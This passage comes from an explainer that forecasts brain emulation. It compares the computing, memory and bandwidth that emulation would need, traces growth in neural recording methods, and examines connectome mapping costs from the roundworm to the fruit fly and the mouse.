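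| 7. Proteome | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10,000,000 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2111 | 2201 |

An electrophysiological model requires 10,000 times the speed of a spiking network but only a quarter more memory. If forecasters don't know which model is necessary, their estimated date is uncertain by 14 years on the supercomputer trend and 26 years on the other trend. Any plausible error in the growth rate over the next few years would matter less than this uncertainty.

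The entries in the table are rough. For a spiking network, the roadmap assumes 10<sup>15</sup> connections, 10 operations per connection at each update, and 1,000 updates a second. Multiplying these gives 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, ten times the total in the table. An appendix estimates 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s for a compartment model, almost 10,000 times less than the main figure for electrophysiology, apparently because the estimate assumes only one update per compartment each second.

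Two simulations described in the roadmap provide a check on the main figures. In one, from 2007, 4,096 processors of an IBM Blue Gene computer simulated 8 million simple spiking neurons with 50 billion synapses, ten times slower than real time. Those processors had a peak speed of about 11 teraflop/s (1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s), so running in real time would have taken about 2,200 FLOP/s per synapse. For a human brain's 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, that comes to about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

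The other simulation, from 2006, used six compartments per neuron and ran almost 6,000 times slower than real time on a machine of similar speed. Scaled up in the same way, it implies 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for a human brain. Both results are close to the table's entries. They assume that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of synapses, and they include any capacity the programs wasted, but they suggest that the roadmap's main figures are about right for programs of that period.

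Five machines on the 2026 list exceed 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, so by this measure a few supercomputers are fast enough for a spiking model of a human brain. Emulating a human brain at the level of electrophysiology would take about 4,500 machines like LineShine. According to the Epoch AI estimate that 翁 cites, the world's working AI capacity equals that of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second at best, so a single electrophysiological emulation would need most of that capacity.

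Emulating a smaller brain would take much less computing power. The roadmap estimates that a mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, which reduces the requirement to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a spiking network and 10<sup>19</sup> for electrophysiology. If an emulation can take 1,000 seconds to simulate one second, the human figure for electrophysiology falls from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, but the memory required stays the same.

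### Checking the forecast for 2019

The supercomputer trend implies that a million dollars should have bought 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s in 2019, but it bought about a hundredth of that. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the price of a V100, then a leading Nvidia chip, as roughly $10,000 for 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. A million dollars would have bought 100 of them, with a combined peak of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and left no money for the servers and cables to connect them.

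The error comes from the roadmap's starting price. Its table lists Roadrunner's petaflop/s as what $1 million bought in 2008, but an appendix puts the machine's price at about $100 million. At that price, $1 million bought 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s in 2008. At the assumed rate of growth, it would have bought 10<sup>16</sup> in 2019, which matches the V100, and would buy 10<sup>18</sup> in about 2026.

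| FLOP/s for $1 million | 2019 | Start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, supercomputer trend | 10<sup>18</sup> | 7.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Same trend, with Roadrunner at $100 million | 10<sup>16</sup> | 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Roadmap, ordinary-computer trend | 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| AI chips at peak speed | 10<sup>16</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

The last figure is Epoch AI's average for chips sold in late 2025. If growth continued at 49% a year, a million dollars would buy about 1.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s by the end of 2026, about an eighth of what a spiking model of a human brain would need. Google's TPU v6e is the best value among the chips in that data. A million dollars would buy about 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s of it, but only at Google's own procurement cost.

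So even the corrected forecast has proved too optimistic, and the forecast for ordinary computers has proved much too pessimistic. Sandberg and Bostrom had foreseen one reason for the second error, remarking that computing might become several orders of magnitude cheaper if a brain model could run on graphics chips.

The comparison favours the AI chips, because the supercomputer trend was for 64-bit arithmetic. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, cost about $1 billion including development and performed 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s in 2020. At that price, a million dollars bought 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. A brain model may not need 64-bit numbers. The roadmap allows only one byte (8 bits) for each state variable at most levels. But synapses often change by tiny amounts, which low-precision arithmetic can round to zero, so modellers would have to test whether low precision alters how the network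 behaves.

### Matching performance without emulation

Some estimates of "the computing power of the brain" are much lower. Carlsmith asked how much speed would be enough to perform the brain's cognitive tasks, defining a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. One example is reading a description of a hard software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One adds up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform its tasks. Another starts with the computing power needed to imitate a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy consumption and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. Carlsmith found 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s plausible,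 thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that performing the brain's tasks requires more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

Ten V100s reached 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in 2019 for about $100,000. This does not show that emulation was affordable, because a program could meet Carlsmith's definition using methods no brain uses. An emulation has to work as the brain does, so it would probably need more computing power, although the top of Carlsmith's range is within a factor of ten of the roadmap's figure for a spiking network.

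Carlsmith's figures also assume that the computer has as much memory and bandwidth as it needs. Carlsmith adds that, in practice, arithmetic is often not the limit on a brain model.

### The largest simulations

Neuroscientists have been running large network models for decades. The roadmap lists several of them, and the sizes and speeds vary enormously.

| Year and computer | Neurons | Synapses | Model of each neuron | Time to simulate one second |
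|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, IBM 3090 | 1,200 | 70,000 | 19 compartments | 3.6 hours |
| 2005, cluster of 27 processors | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | Simple spiking | 50 days |
| 2006, IBM Blue Gene | 22 million | 11 billion | 6 compartments | 1.7 hours |
| 2007, IBM Blue Gene | 8 million | 50 billion | Simple spiking | 10 seconds |

The 2005 simulation, by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, already had as many neurons and synapses as a human brain. He did not have the memory needed to store the strengths of the synapses, about 10,000 terabytes. His program instead generated the random wiring again at every step, which saved memory but took far more time. An emulation could not do this, because a real brain's wiring does not come from a short formula, so the computer has to store it.

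GPUs have since made large simulations much more practical. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single GPU can now run a network the size of an insect's nervous system, and that large GPU clusters have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain. The simulations on clusters used simplified neurons, and more detailed models are generally smaller. The Allen Institute mentions a model of 230,000 neurons in a column of the mouse's visual cortex.

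According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory capacity and the links between processors now limit mammal-sized simulations more than arithmetic does. The roadmap's figures help to explain why. A spiking model of a human brain holds 8 bytes for each of 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. If it updates all of them 1,000 times a second, it has to read 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> bytes a second to perform 10<sup>18</sup> or 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or roughly one operation per byte. At that ratio, processors spend most of their time waiting for data, because they can do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch data.

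Programmers can avoid much of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. But spikes arrive at irregular times and go to neurons whose data is scattered through memory, which makes the data slow to read. Memory access speed has also improved far less than capacity. At the roadmap's rates, access speed takes 18.9 years to grow tenfold, and in that time the memory a dollar buys grows almost 9,000-fold.

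Sandberg and Bostrom thought this might force emulations to use many processors, each with its own small memory. The processors then have to send spikes to one another, and the links between them become the constraint. The 2006 simulation's speed grew in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but with 8,192 it lost 23% to overhead. The 2007 team reduced the number of messages by sending all the spikes from one processor to another together.

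Supercomputer rankings show how much data movement can matter. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes a second test, HPCG, that represents data-intensive work better than Linpack does. LineShine scores 22 petaflop/s on HPCG, 1% of its Linpack speed. In 2025, researchers ran a model of the mouse cortex on Fugaku, which has a fifth of LineShine's Linpack speed but almost three quarters of its HPCG score. Comparing the two machines by Linpack alone would greatly overstate the difference for a program that mostly moves data.

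The constraint would probably change with the level of detail. At the level of electrophysiology, the roadmap's figures imply about 100 operations per byte read, so arithmetic could become the main limit again. If spiking neurons turned out to be too simple, a project would then need far faster processors as well as slightly more memory.

A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without containing much knowledge about one. Sandberg and Bostrom observed that modellers chose the number of neurons to fit the available computer, and drew the differences between neurons from random distributions instead of scans. The wiring in Izhikevich's simulation was also random. Doubling its number of neurons would have required a larger computer or more time, but no new experiments.

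The size of the largest brain simulation should count as a measure of computing power. Whether the simulation matches a real brain is a separate test. Zanichelli and colleagues note that laboratories have rarely both mapped the wiring and recorded the activity of the same animal's brain. The Allen Institute estimates that emulating a human brain would take roughly an entire data center, and adds that even with far more computing power, scientists could still have gaps in their knowledge of some neurons.

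## How to measure growth in recordings of brain activity

Neuroscience's counterpart to the computing curves is the number of neurons an experiment can record at once. With electrodes, that number has doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. The doubling time is less than three years in measures that include newer optical methods. Recording capacity therefore grows much more slowly than computing power or about as fast, depending on the measure.

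Recordings are only brain data, so knowledge of the brain's components could grow faster or slower than the supply of them.

### Three ways to record neurons

An electrode is a metal contact that measures the voltage in the surrounding tissue, which spikes whenever a nearby neuron fires. It can time these spikes to within a fraction of a millisecond, but only for neurons close by. According to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013), the signal loses almost two thirds of its strength every 28 micrometres or so, and disappears into the background noise 100 to 200 micrometres from the cell. One contact often picks up several neurons, so software has to use the shapes of the spikes to work out which cell produced each one, a step called spike sorting.

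Neuropixels, a silicon probe introduced in 2017, has nearly 1,000 contacts along a shaft thinner than a hair. The contacts are so close together that each spike appears on several of them, which makes neurons easier to tell apart.

Calcium imaging uses light instead. Calcium flows into a neuron after it fires, so researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, and film them through a microscope. The microscope has to scan parts of the brain in turn. *ZAPBench* (2025), a test of models that predict brain activity, uses a recording of a six-day-old zebrafish. Lasers lit one thin layer of its brain at a time, and the microscope moved up by 4 micrometres for each new layer. Scanning the whole brain took about a second, but a spike lasts only about two milliseconds. A faster microscope would help only up to a point, because the calcium signal changes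 slowly.

Voltage imaging replaces the calcium indicator with one that responds directly to the voltage across the cell's membrane. It can detect single spikes, and even signals too weak to make a neuron fire. But the microscope has to take hundreds or thousands of frames a second, so it collects little light in each. Neuroscience News' *Engineers Redefined Light Delivery to Track Neural Firing* explains that a stronger laser gives a clearer signal but also heats the tissue. FlatMux, a microscope that researchers announced in July 2026, splits its laser beam into precisely timed pulses to make better use of the light. Rockefeller University's *Novel tool gives researchers a better view of brain wiring* reports that FlatMux recorded almost 200 neurons at once in awake mice, at up to 2,000 frames a second.

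| Method | Neurons recorded at once | Samples per second | Depth | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Hundreds to several thousand | Thousands | Wherever a probe can go, but only close to it | Weeks to months |
| Calcium imaging | Up to about 1 million in mice | Usually 1 to 30 | Mostly near the surface in mice, the whole brain in transparent animals | Minutes to hours |
| Voltage imaging | Almost 200 in mice with FlatMux, tens of thousands in larval zebrafish | 200 to 2,000 | About 500 micrometres in mice | Short |

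### The seven-year doubling time

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies published since the 1950s and noted how many neurons each had recorded at the same time. Musacchio describes in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* how they plotted the largest numbers from each era on a logarithmic scale and found that the points lay close to a straight line. On that line, the number of neurons doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. That margin reflects only how well the line fits past data, not the possibility that the trend will change.

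Stevenson and Kording expected experimenters to reach about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. In 2013 Marblestone and colleagues estimated that electrode arrays could record about 250 neurons. With a doubling time of 7.4 years, that number would quadruple to about 1,000 in 15 years. Progress was somewhat faster. The Allen Institute's *New silicon probes record activity of hundreds of neurons simultaneously* reported more than 700 neurons from two Neuropixels probes in 2017, and the best recordings now contain several thousand.

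The count includes only neurons that spike sorting can separate. Marblestone and colleagues note that in some brain areas up to 90% of certain types of neuron may be effectively silent, firing less than once every ten seconds. The count can miss such a neuron even when an electrode is right beside it.

Whether the neurons were recorded at the same time also matters. EARA's *Hair-thin probes advance brain research across species* describes a project that combined recordings of more than 620,000 neurons from 139 mice, an average of about 4,500 per mouse. Putting 620,000 on Stevenson and Kording's graph would therefore overstate the capacity of the probes more than a hundredfold.

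Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly shorter. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a continually updated dataset that covers only electrodes, still gives about seven years. But *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of how neuroscience might make AI safer, mentions a more recent estimate by Stevenson of six years. The review also used a language model to search for further studies, and found a doubling time of 5.2 years for electrode recordings made after 1990.

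This could mean that growth is accelerating. A curve with a shrinking doubling time fits the electrode counts better than a straight line, and puts the current doubling time at 3.6 years. But other reasonable fits to the same counts give 4.5 to 5.6 years, partly because some statistical models give more weight to the largest recordings. Nine of the ten largest electrode recordings in the *NeuroAI for AI Safety* collection used Neuropixels probes with several shafts. The apparent acceleration may therefore come largely from one successful product, and sustaining it would require another improvement of that size.

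### Adding optical methods

In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) added imaging studies to the graph. They found that electrodes had kept to the predicted trend while calcium imaging had exceeded it. By then, imaging had reached a million neurons in the mouse, about a tenth of its cortex. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* later put the doubling time for imaging at 1.6 years, slightly shorter than that of computing's price-performance.

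If the imaging record of a million neurons doubled every 1.6 years from 2021, it would pass 400 million by 2035, but a mouse has only about 75 million neurons. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* predicts 10 million for that year. Its prediction is lower because the paper fits its trend line to all the recordings in the collection, most of which are much smaller than the record. Another reason for caution about the 1.6-year estimate is that the imaging series started recently, which tends to make growth look fast.

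The larger difficulty is that electrodes and calcium imaging do not measure the same thing. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) warns that the meaning of "recording from N neurons" has come to vary as methods have diversified, so a graph of the largest N over time leaves a good deal out. Urai and colleagues describe two studies that showed mice the same set of images. Researchers using Neuropixels electrodes could identify which part of the visual field a neuron responded to for up to 70% of the neurons they recorded in the primary visual cortex. Another team, using calcium imaging, found that many neurons did not respond to the images. Electrodes favour cells with large or frequent spikes, which probably explains part of the difference. A thousand neurons recorded with electrodes are therefore a different sample of the brain from a thousand recorded with a microscope,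 and the recordings also differ in quality.

### Measuring bandwidth

One way to compare the methods is to count measurements per second. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate a recording's data bandwidth by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of useful samples per second, capped at 200. This bandwidth grew about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025.

A hundredfold increase over 17 years is 6.64 doublings, or one every 2.6 years. Since "about a hundredfold" is a round number, the true figure could easily be 50 or 200, which would give a doubling time of 3.0 or 2.2 years. The trend that Stevenson and Kording found would have produced only a fivefold increase over the same period.

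Data from 2013 show how much the choice of measure matters. Marblestone and colleagues compared an electrode array that recorded about 250 neurons with a microscope that recorded about 100,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish once every 1.25 seconds.

| Measure | Electrode array | Calcium imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 250 | 100,000 |
| Measurements per second, at most 200 per neuron | 50,000 | 80,000 |
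| Measurements per second, at most 1,000 per neuron | 250,000 | 80,000 |

The microscope records 400 times as many neurons as the electrodes, but its bandwidth is only 1.6 times as high when capped at 200 samples per second per neuron. If the cap were 1,000, the electrodes' bandwidth would be three times as high as the microscope's. Zanichelli and colleagues chose 200 as a compromise between the speeds of the two methods. Marblestone and colleagues consider 1,000 necessary to separate the fastest spikes, since some neurons fire 500 times a second.

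The doubling times of 7.4 and 2.6 years differ for several reasons. The longer one comes from five decades of electrode recordings, most of them made before Neuropixels existed. The shorter one covers only the years since 2008, includes imaging, and accounts for recording speed as well as the number of neurons. In larval zebrafish, for example, microscopes now cover about 80% of the brain, so the number of recorded neurons can hardly grow. But scanning the brain 200 times per second instead of once would raise the bandwidth 200-fold.

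The number of neurons is better for judging how much of a brain an experiment covers, and bandwidth is better for judging how closely it follows the activity. Both leave out how long the recording lasts. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even the longest recordings cover at most about a hundredth of an animal's life.

Bandwidth in this sense also differs from information. Suppose a neuron fires 5 times a second at random and an experimenter checks it 1,000 times a second. The chance of a spike at each check is p = 0.005, so each check yields −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p), or about 0.045 bits of information. A thousand checks yield only about 45 bits, because nearly every check finds no spike. Neurons that tend to fire together add even less information per neuron. Doubling the number of measurements will usually less than double the information gained about the brain.

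### Extrapolating to a human brain

Going from 10,000 neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain is an 8.6-million-fold increase, or 23 doublings. A starting point of 10,000 is somewhat high for electrodes and low for calcium imaging.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Time for 23 doublings | Year reached, counting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, Stevenson and Kording | 7.4 years | 170 years | 2196 |
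| Electrodes after 1990 | 5.2 years | 120 years | 2146 |
| Bandwidth since 2008 | 2.6 years | 60 years | 2086 |
| Imaging after 1990 | 1.6 years | 37 years | 2063 |

The last of these would shorten to 26 years if we started from the million neurons that microscopes can already record in mice. The bandwidth row also assumes that all future improvement goes into recording more neurons rather than recording them faster.

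The years in the table span more than a century, and there are good reasons not to trust any of them. Each growth rate comes from records set in whichever animals suit the method best, and the rate for people could be quite different. Calcium imaging of whole brains works in larval zebrafish because they are small and transparent, and the million-neuron recordings come from the outer part of a mouse's brain. Human brains are large and opaque, and both optical methods normally require genetic modification. Researchers record single neurons in people only in clinical settings, from very small parts of the brain.

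Urai and colleagues extrapolated only to the mouse, and they expected it to take between 20 and 100 years before researchers could record every neuron in even a mouse's brain.

### Physical limits

Marblestone and colleagues estimated what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse's brain 1,000 times a second. They stress that their figures are first approximations.

Heat is one constraint. Brain tissue can tolerate a rise of about 2 °C for some hours, which in a mouse's brain corresponds to about 40 milliwatts of extra power, or about half a nanowatt for each of its 75 million neurons. Electronics implanted in the brain would have had to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient to stay within this limit. Heat also constrains some microscopes, which use intense laser pulses to make indicators deep in the tissue glow. Lighting up the whole brain this way would overheat it in all but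 very short experiments, unless chemists develop indicators that absorb the light much more readily.

Light also scatters in brain tissue, typically after travelling 25 to 200 micrometres, and a mouse's brain is several millimetres across. A camera outside the brain therefore receives a blurred mixture of light from deep neurons. Marblestone and colleagues suggest placing tiny light detectors inside the brain or correcting the scattering by computer, but ordinary improvements in cameras do not provide either.

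Electrodes avoid the scattering but take up space. Marblestone and colleagues assume that a recording device can displace at most 1% of the brain, though they call this a first guess. With the spike-sorting software of 2013, recording every neuron would have required about 7.5 million contacts. If each had its own wire to the surface, with an average length of 4 millimetres, the wires could be at most about 0.4 micrometres thick. Marblestone and colleagues cite experiments with electrodes that were 50 micrometres thick. With spike sorting close to its theoretical limit, 750,000 contacts might be enough, and the wires could be up to about 1.3 micrometres thick.

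Neuropixels probes save space by putting many contacts on one shaft. Each shaft measures 70 by 20 micrometres across, so about 750 would fit within the 1% limit if each extended 4 millimetres into the brain. At 350 neurons per probe, as in the 2017 recordings, they would record about 260,000 neurons, or a third of 1% of those in the mouse's brain. The number of neurons recorded with electrodes could keep doubling every 7.4 years for about four decades before reaching that total, which is still far short of a whole brain.

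None of these limits applies to every possible method, and a new kind of sensor might avoid several of them. But the growth rates are for methods that face these limits. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its activity, and then inferring the activity of larger brains from scans. If that works, emulating a human brain will not require recording its 86 billion neurons.

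### Whole-brain recordings so far

Researchers often describe recordings of worms and young fish as "whole-brain", but these recordings usually cover only most of the neurons, and too slowly to separate individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires recording single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons at once. As of September 2025, no method had met this standard in any animal.

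*Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest attempt since then. The team's microscope scans the fish's entire brain 200 times a second, about 200 times as fast as the recording behind *ZAPBench*. But according to MIT's *High-speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across the brain*, the voltage indicator did not reach every neuron, though the team had hoped it would, so the recording contains only some of the brain's cells. The samples are also five milliseconds apart, so the fastest neurons can fire two or three times between samples.

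The best recordings in the roundworm cover about half of its 302 neurons. Electrodes in a mouse routinely record more than 302 neurons, so something other than the number of neurons that instruments can handle must limit recordings in the worm.

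## How to measure growth in maps of brain wiring

In 1986, biologists published the first connectome, a map of the connections between an animal's neurons. It covered the 302 neurons of the roundworm. The largest complete connectome now covers the 166,700 neurons in the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. That is an average of one doubling every 4.4 years, which is faster than the growth in electrode recording but slower than the growth in the price-performance of computers. The cost of mapping each neuron has halved about every 5.3 years, and some forecasters expect it to fall much faster in future.

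Mapping has a large advantage over recording because it uses dead tissue. A laboratory can take as long as it likes and avoids the limits that heat and scattered light place on recordings.

### Making a connectome

Technicians pump preserving chemicals through the brain, remove it, and stain it with heavy metals such as osmium so that cell membranes stand out. They then cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, or shave thin layers off a block and image each newly exposed surface.

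Electron microscopes image the tissue at a resolution of about 10 nanometres. At that resolution a cubic millimetre contains 10<sup>15</sup> voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of the brain of a female fruit fly, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

Software then aligns the images and traces the neurons through them, but it makes two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge joins two separate neurons. Human proofreaders look for these mistakes and correct them.

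Even rare mistakes matter, because nerve fibres are long. A fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 sections if each is 20 nanometres thick. If the software makes an average of one error per 100,000 sections, it will follow about 61% of such fibres without an error, but fewer than 1% of fibres one centimetre long.

| Step | Main expense | Effect of cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing and staining | Skilled work, and time for chemicals to soak in | None |
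| Slicing | Skilled work and cutting equipment | None |
| Imaging | Microscopes and their upkeep | Little |
| Aligning and tracing | Processors and storage | Large |
| Correction | Proofreaders' time | Large, but only if software can do the work |

Tracing has improved far more than computer chips. Schons estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that processing images of a whole mouse brain on 1,000 GPUs would have taken 226 years in 2022 and one or two years by 2025. Chips improved only a few-fold in that time, so most of the gain must have come from better algorithms.

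Storage is still a large expense. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that the data for a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte (10<sup>18</sup> bytes) and the data for a human brain more than 2,000 exabytes. Compression can reduce this by a factor of up to 128 without making the neurons harder to trace.

Imaging time depends on the microscopes, so a faster computer would not shorten it. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and can capture 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but loading samples and repairs bring the average down to between 100 and 200 million. At 200 million voxels a second each, twenty of them would take about four years to image a mouse brain. The microscopes may get cheaper, and Schons mentions a group that matched the speed of new equipment with refurbished microscopes at a tenth of the price.

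### Brains mapped so far

| Published | Animal and part | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Roundworm, whole nervous system | 302 | Complete, after about a decade of work by hand |
| 2022 | Larval zebrafish, whole brain | About 100,000 | Imaged, with tracing and correction unfinished |
| 2024 | Female fruit fly, whole brain | 139,255 | Complete, after about 33 person-years of correction |
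| 2024 | Human cortex, 1 mm³ | About 16,000 | Traced by software, 104 neurons corrected |
| 2025 | Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | Traced by software, about 1,700 neurons corrected |
| 2026 | Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Complete, after seven microscopes ran for a year |

The 1986 map combined images from several worms. Biologists have since mapped about ten individual worms, of both sexes and at several ages, but they did not move on to a much larger animal until image-recognition software improved in the 2010s. A map of half a fruit fly's brain followed in 2020.

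FlyWire, the collaboration that mapped the female fly's brain, began correcting the software's tracing in 2019 and published the result in October 2024. The corrections took 33 person-years, or about 28 minutes per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. Tracing a neuron by hand took around 11 hours in earlier work, so the software had removed most of the labour.

The male fly's map appeared in the journal *Cell* in September 2026. The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces before imaging it, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a circuit from the eyes to the legs.

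The mammal samples are much less complete. The mouse sample is about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, and the human sample is about 0.00007% of a human's. Proofreaders had corrected fewer than 2% of the mouse neurons by January 2025, and fewer than 1% of the human ones. Plotting all 120,000 neurons from the mouse sample next to the fly's 139,255 would therefore compare a mostly uncorrected map with a finished one. A fair chart would have separate lines for imaged, traced and corrected tissue.

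Larval zebrafish may be next. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish and then imaged its brain. Schons expected the team to finish the fish's connectome in 2026. For mice, the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme in 2023, which includes projects to image 10 mm³, or about 2% of the brain. Changes in the agency's priorities seem to have affected one of these projects in 2025, but the technical work has apparently continued.

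### Cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the full cost of each connectome, from preparing the tissue to correcting the map, and adjust it for inflation. Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron in the original worm project and about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish work. Schons gives about $214 per neuron for the fruit fly.

A fall from $16,500 to $100 is a factor of 165, or 7.4 halvings. Over the 39 years from 1986 to 2025, that is one halving every 5.3 years.

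| Start and end of the series | Fall in cost | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Worm in 1986 to zebrafish in 2025 | 165-fold | 5.3 |
| Worm in 1986 to fruit fly in 2024 | 77-fold | 6.1 |
| Worm in 1986 to mouse in 2025, at $1,000 | 16.5-fold | 9.6 |
| Zebrafish in 2025 to the projected $1 in 2030 | 100-fold | 0.75 |

The price of computing has halved roughly every two years. If the cost of mapping a neuron had fallen that fast since 1986, it would now be about two cents.

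An average over 39 years can hide a recent acceleration, though. Progress was slow for a long time after the worm's wiring was mapped. If the cost had stayed at $16,500 until 2010 and only then started to fall, it would have halved every two years since, about as fast as the price of computing. The recent rate is probably somewhere between that and the 39-year average, but we can't tell where from a handful of projects on different animals.

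The last row of the table is a projection from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the research that Schons led. For the projection to hold, the cost would have to halve every nine months. At the historical rate, it would still be about $52 in 2030 and would not reach $1 until about 2060. The projection is based on budgets for large projects in which software does almost all the correction, not on the historical trend.

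### Why neurons are not equal units

Cost per neuron counts mapping a worm's neuron as the same amount of work as mapping a mouse's. The worm is about a millimetre long, and its neurons have few branches. In a mammal, a single neuron can have thousands of synapses, and its main fibre can run for centimetres, with the longest from the human brain reaching the lower spine.

The male fly's map has about 740 synapses per neuron, and the mouse sample has about 4,400. The time needed to correct each neuron differs even more. A proofreader needs 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can need 40 hours for a complicated mouse neuron, and even then usually corrects only the branches near the cell body. At $10 an hour, 40 hours of work costs $400, and laboratories that buy it as a service may pay $500 to $1,000.

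Growth could also be measured by the volume of tissue mapped. A mouse brain contains about 70 million neurons in 500 mm³, or some 7,000 cubic micrometres per neuron. By the round figures in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a mouse brain is 10,000 times as large as a fly's but has only 500 times as many neurons, so it has 20 times as much tissue per neuron.

Measured by volume, a mouse brain costs less to map than a fly brain. At $1,000 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost about 14 cents per cubic micrometre, while the fly brain cost about 60 cents. Volume is not a perfect unit either, because the fly's fibres are thinner and need sharper images. Still, the high cost per mouse neuron does not mean the methods work badly in mice.

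A forecast about one species can avoid the problem by using the total cost of its connectome. For a historical trend, it is safest to compare the same kind of neuron at different dates. Zanichelli and colleagues report one such comparison, from a developer of tracing software. In a newer sample of mouse hippocampus, proofreaders corrected one type of neuron about five times as efficiently as before. A similar gain in the cortex would cut the cost of correcting a neuron from $400 to about $80.

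### Expansion, barcodes and automatic correction

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show finer detail. Researchers soak the tissue in chemicals that form a gel, which then swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly in every direction. An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. After the tissue swells 16-fold in each direction, the microscope can distinguish structures that were originally about 16 nanometres apart.

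In 2025 a team used this approach, which they called LICONN, to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex. Their microscope resolved about 20 nanometres across each image and 50 in depth, and imaged roughly a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with 80 years for a 91-beam electron microscope. But light microscopes are far cheaper and easier to obtain, and a project could run many at once. They can also show which proteins are at each synapse, while electron microscopes miss most of these proteins.

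E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, makes neurons easier to trace by using viruses to give each one a barcode, which is a random combination of 18 proteins. Researchers stain the proteins in several rounds to make the barcode visible along the neuron's whole length. If the tracing software loses a fibre at a damaged section, it can look for the same barcode on the other side. In a sample of about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with single-colour staining.

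If each protein is either present or absent, 18 proteins give 2<sup>18</sup>, or about 262,000, combinations. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so an average of 270 neurons would share each combination, and software would still need their positions to tell them apart. Getting the viruses into the cells is a harder problem. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells when injected into the bloodstream.

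PATHFINDER, which Google researchers described in 2025, automates much of the correction. It proposes several ways to join the fragments that the tracing software leaves. A second neural network, trained on neurons that people have already checked, scores how much each result looks like a real neuron. With this help, people can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

Zanichelli and colleagues report this as an 84-fold gain in throughput. Schons derives the same figure by taking the older speed as 800 cubic micrometres an hour, which he says corresponds to a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of about 100,000 person-years for a mouse. But covering 500 mm³ in 100,000 person-years, at 2,000 hours a year, works out to 2,500 cubic micrometres an hour, which would make the gain about 27-fold. Either figure could be right, because the person-years are only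 an order-of-magnitude estimate. Nobody has yet shown that PATHFINDER does as well on lower-quality images.

### The cost of a mouse or human connectome

| Estimate | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, Wellcome Trust in 2023 | $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for correction | People correct the whole map |
| Several mice, leading figures in E11 Bio's barcoding work | $150 million over three years | Barcodes make correction unnecessary |
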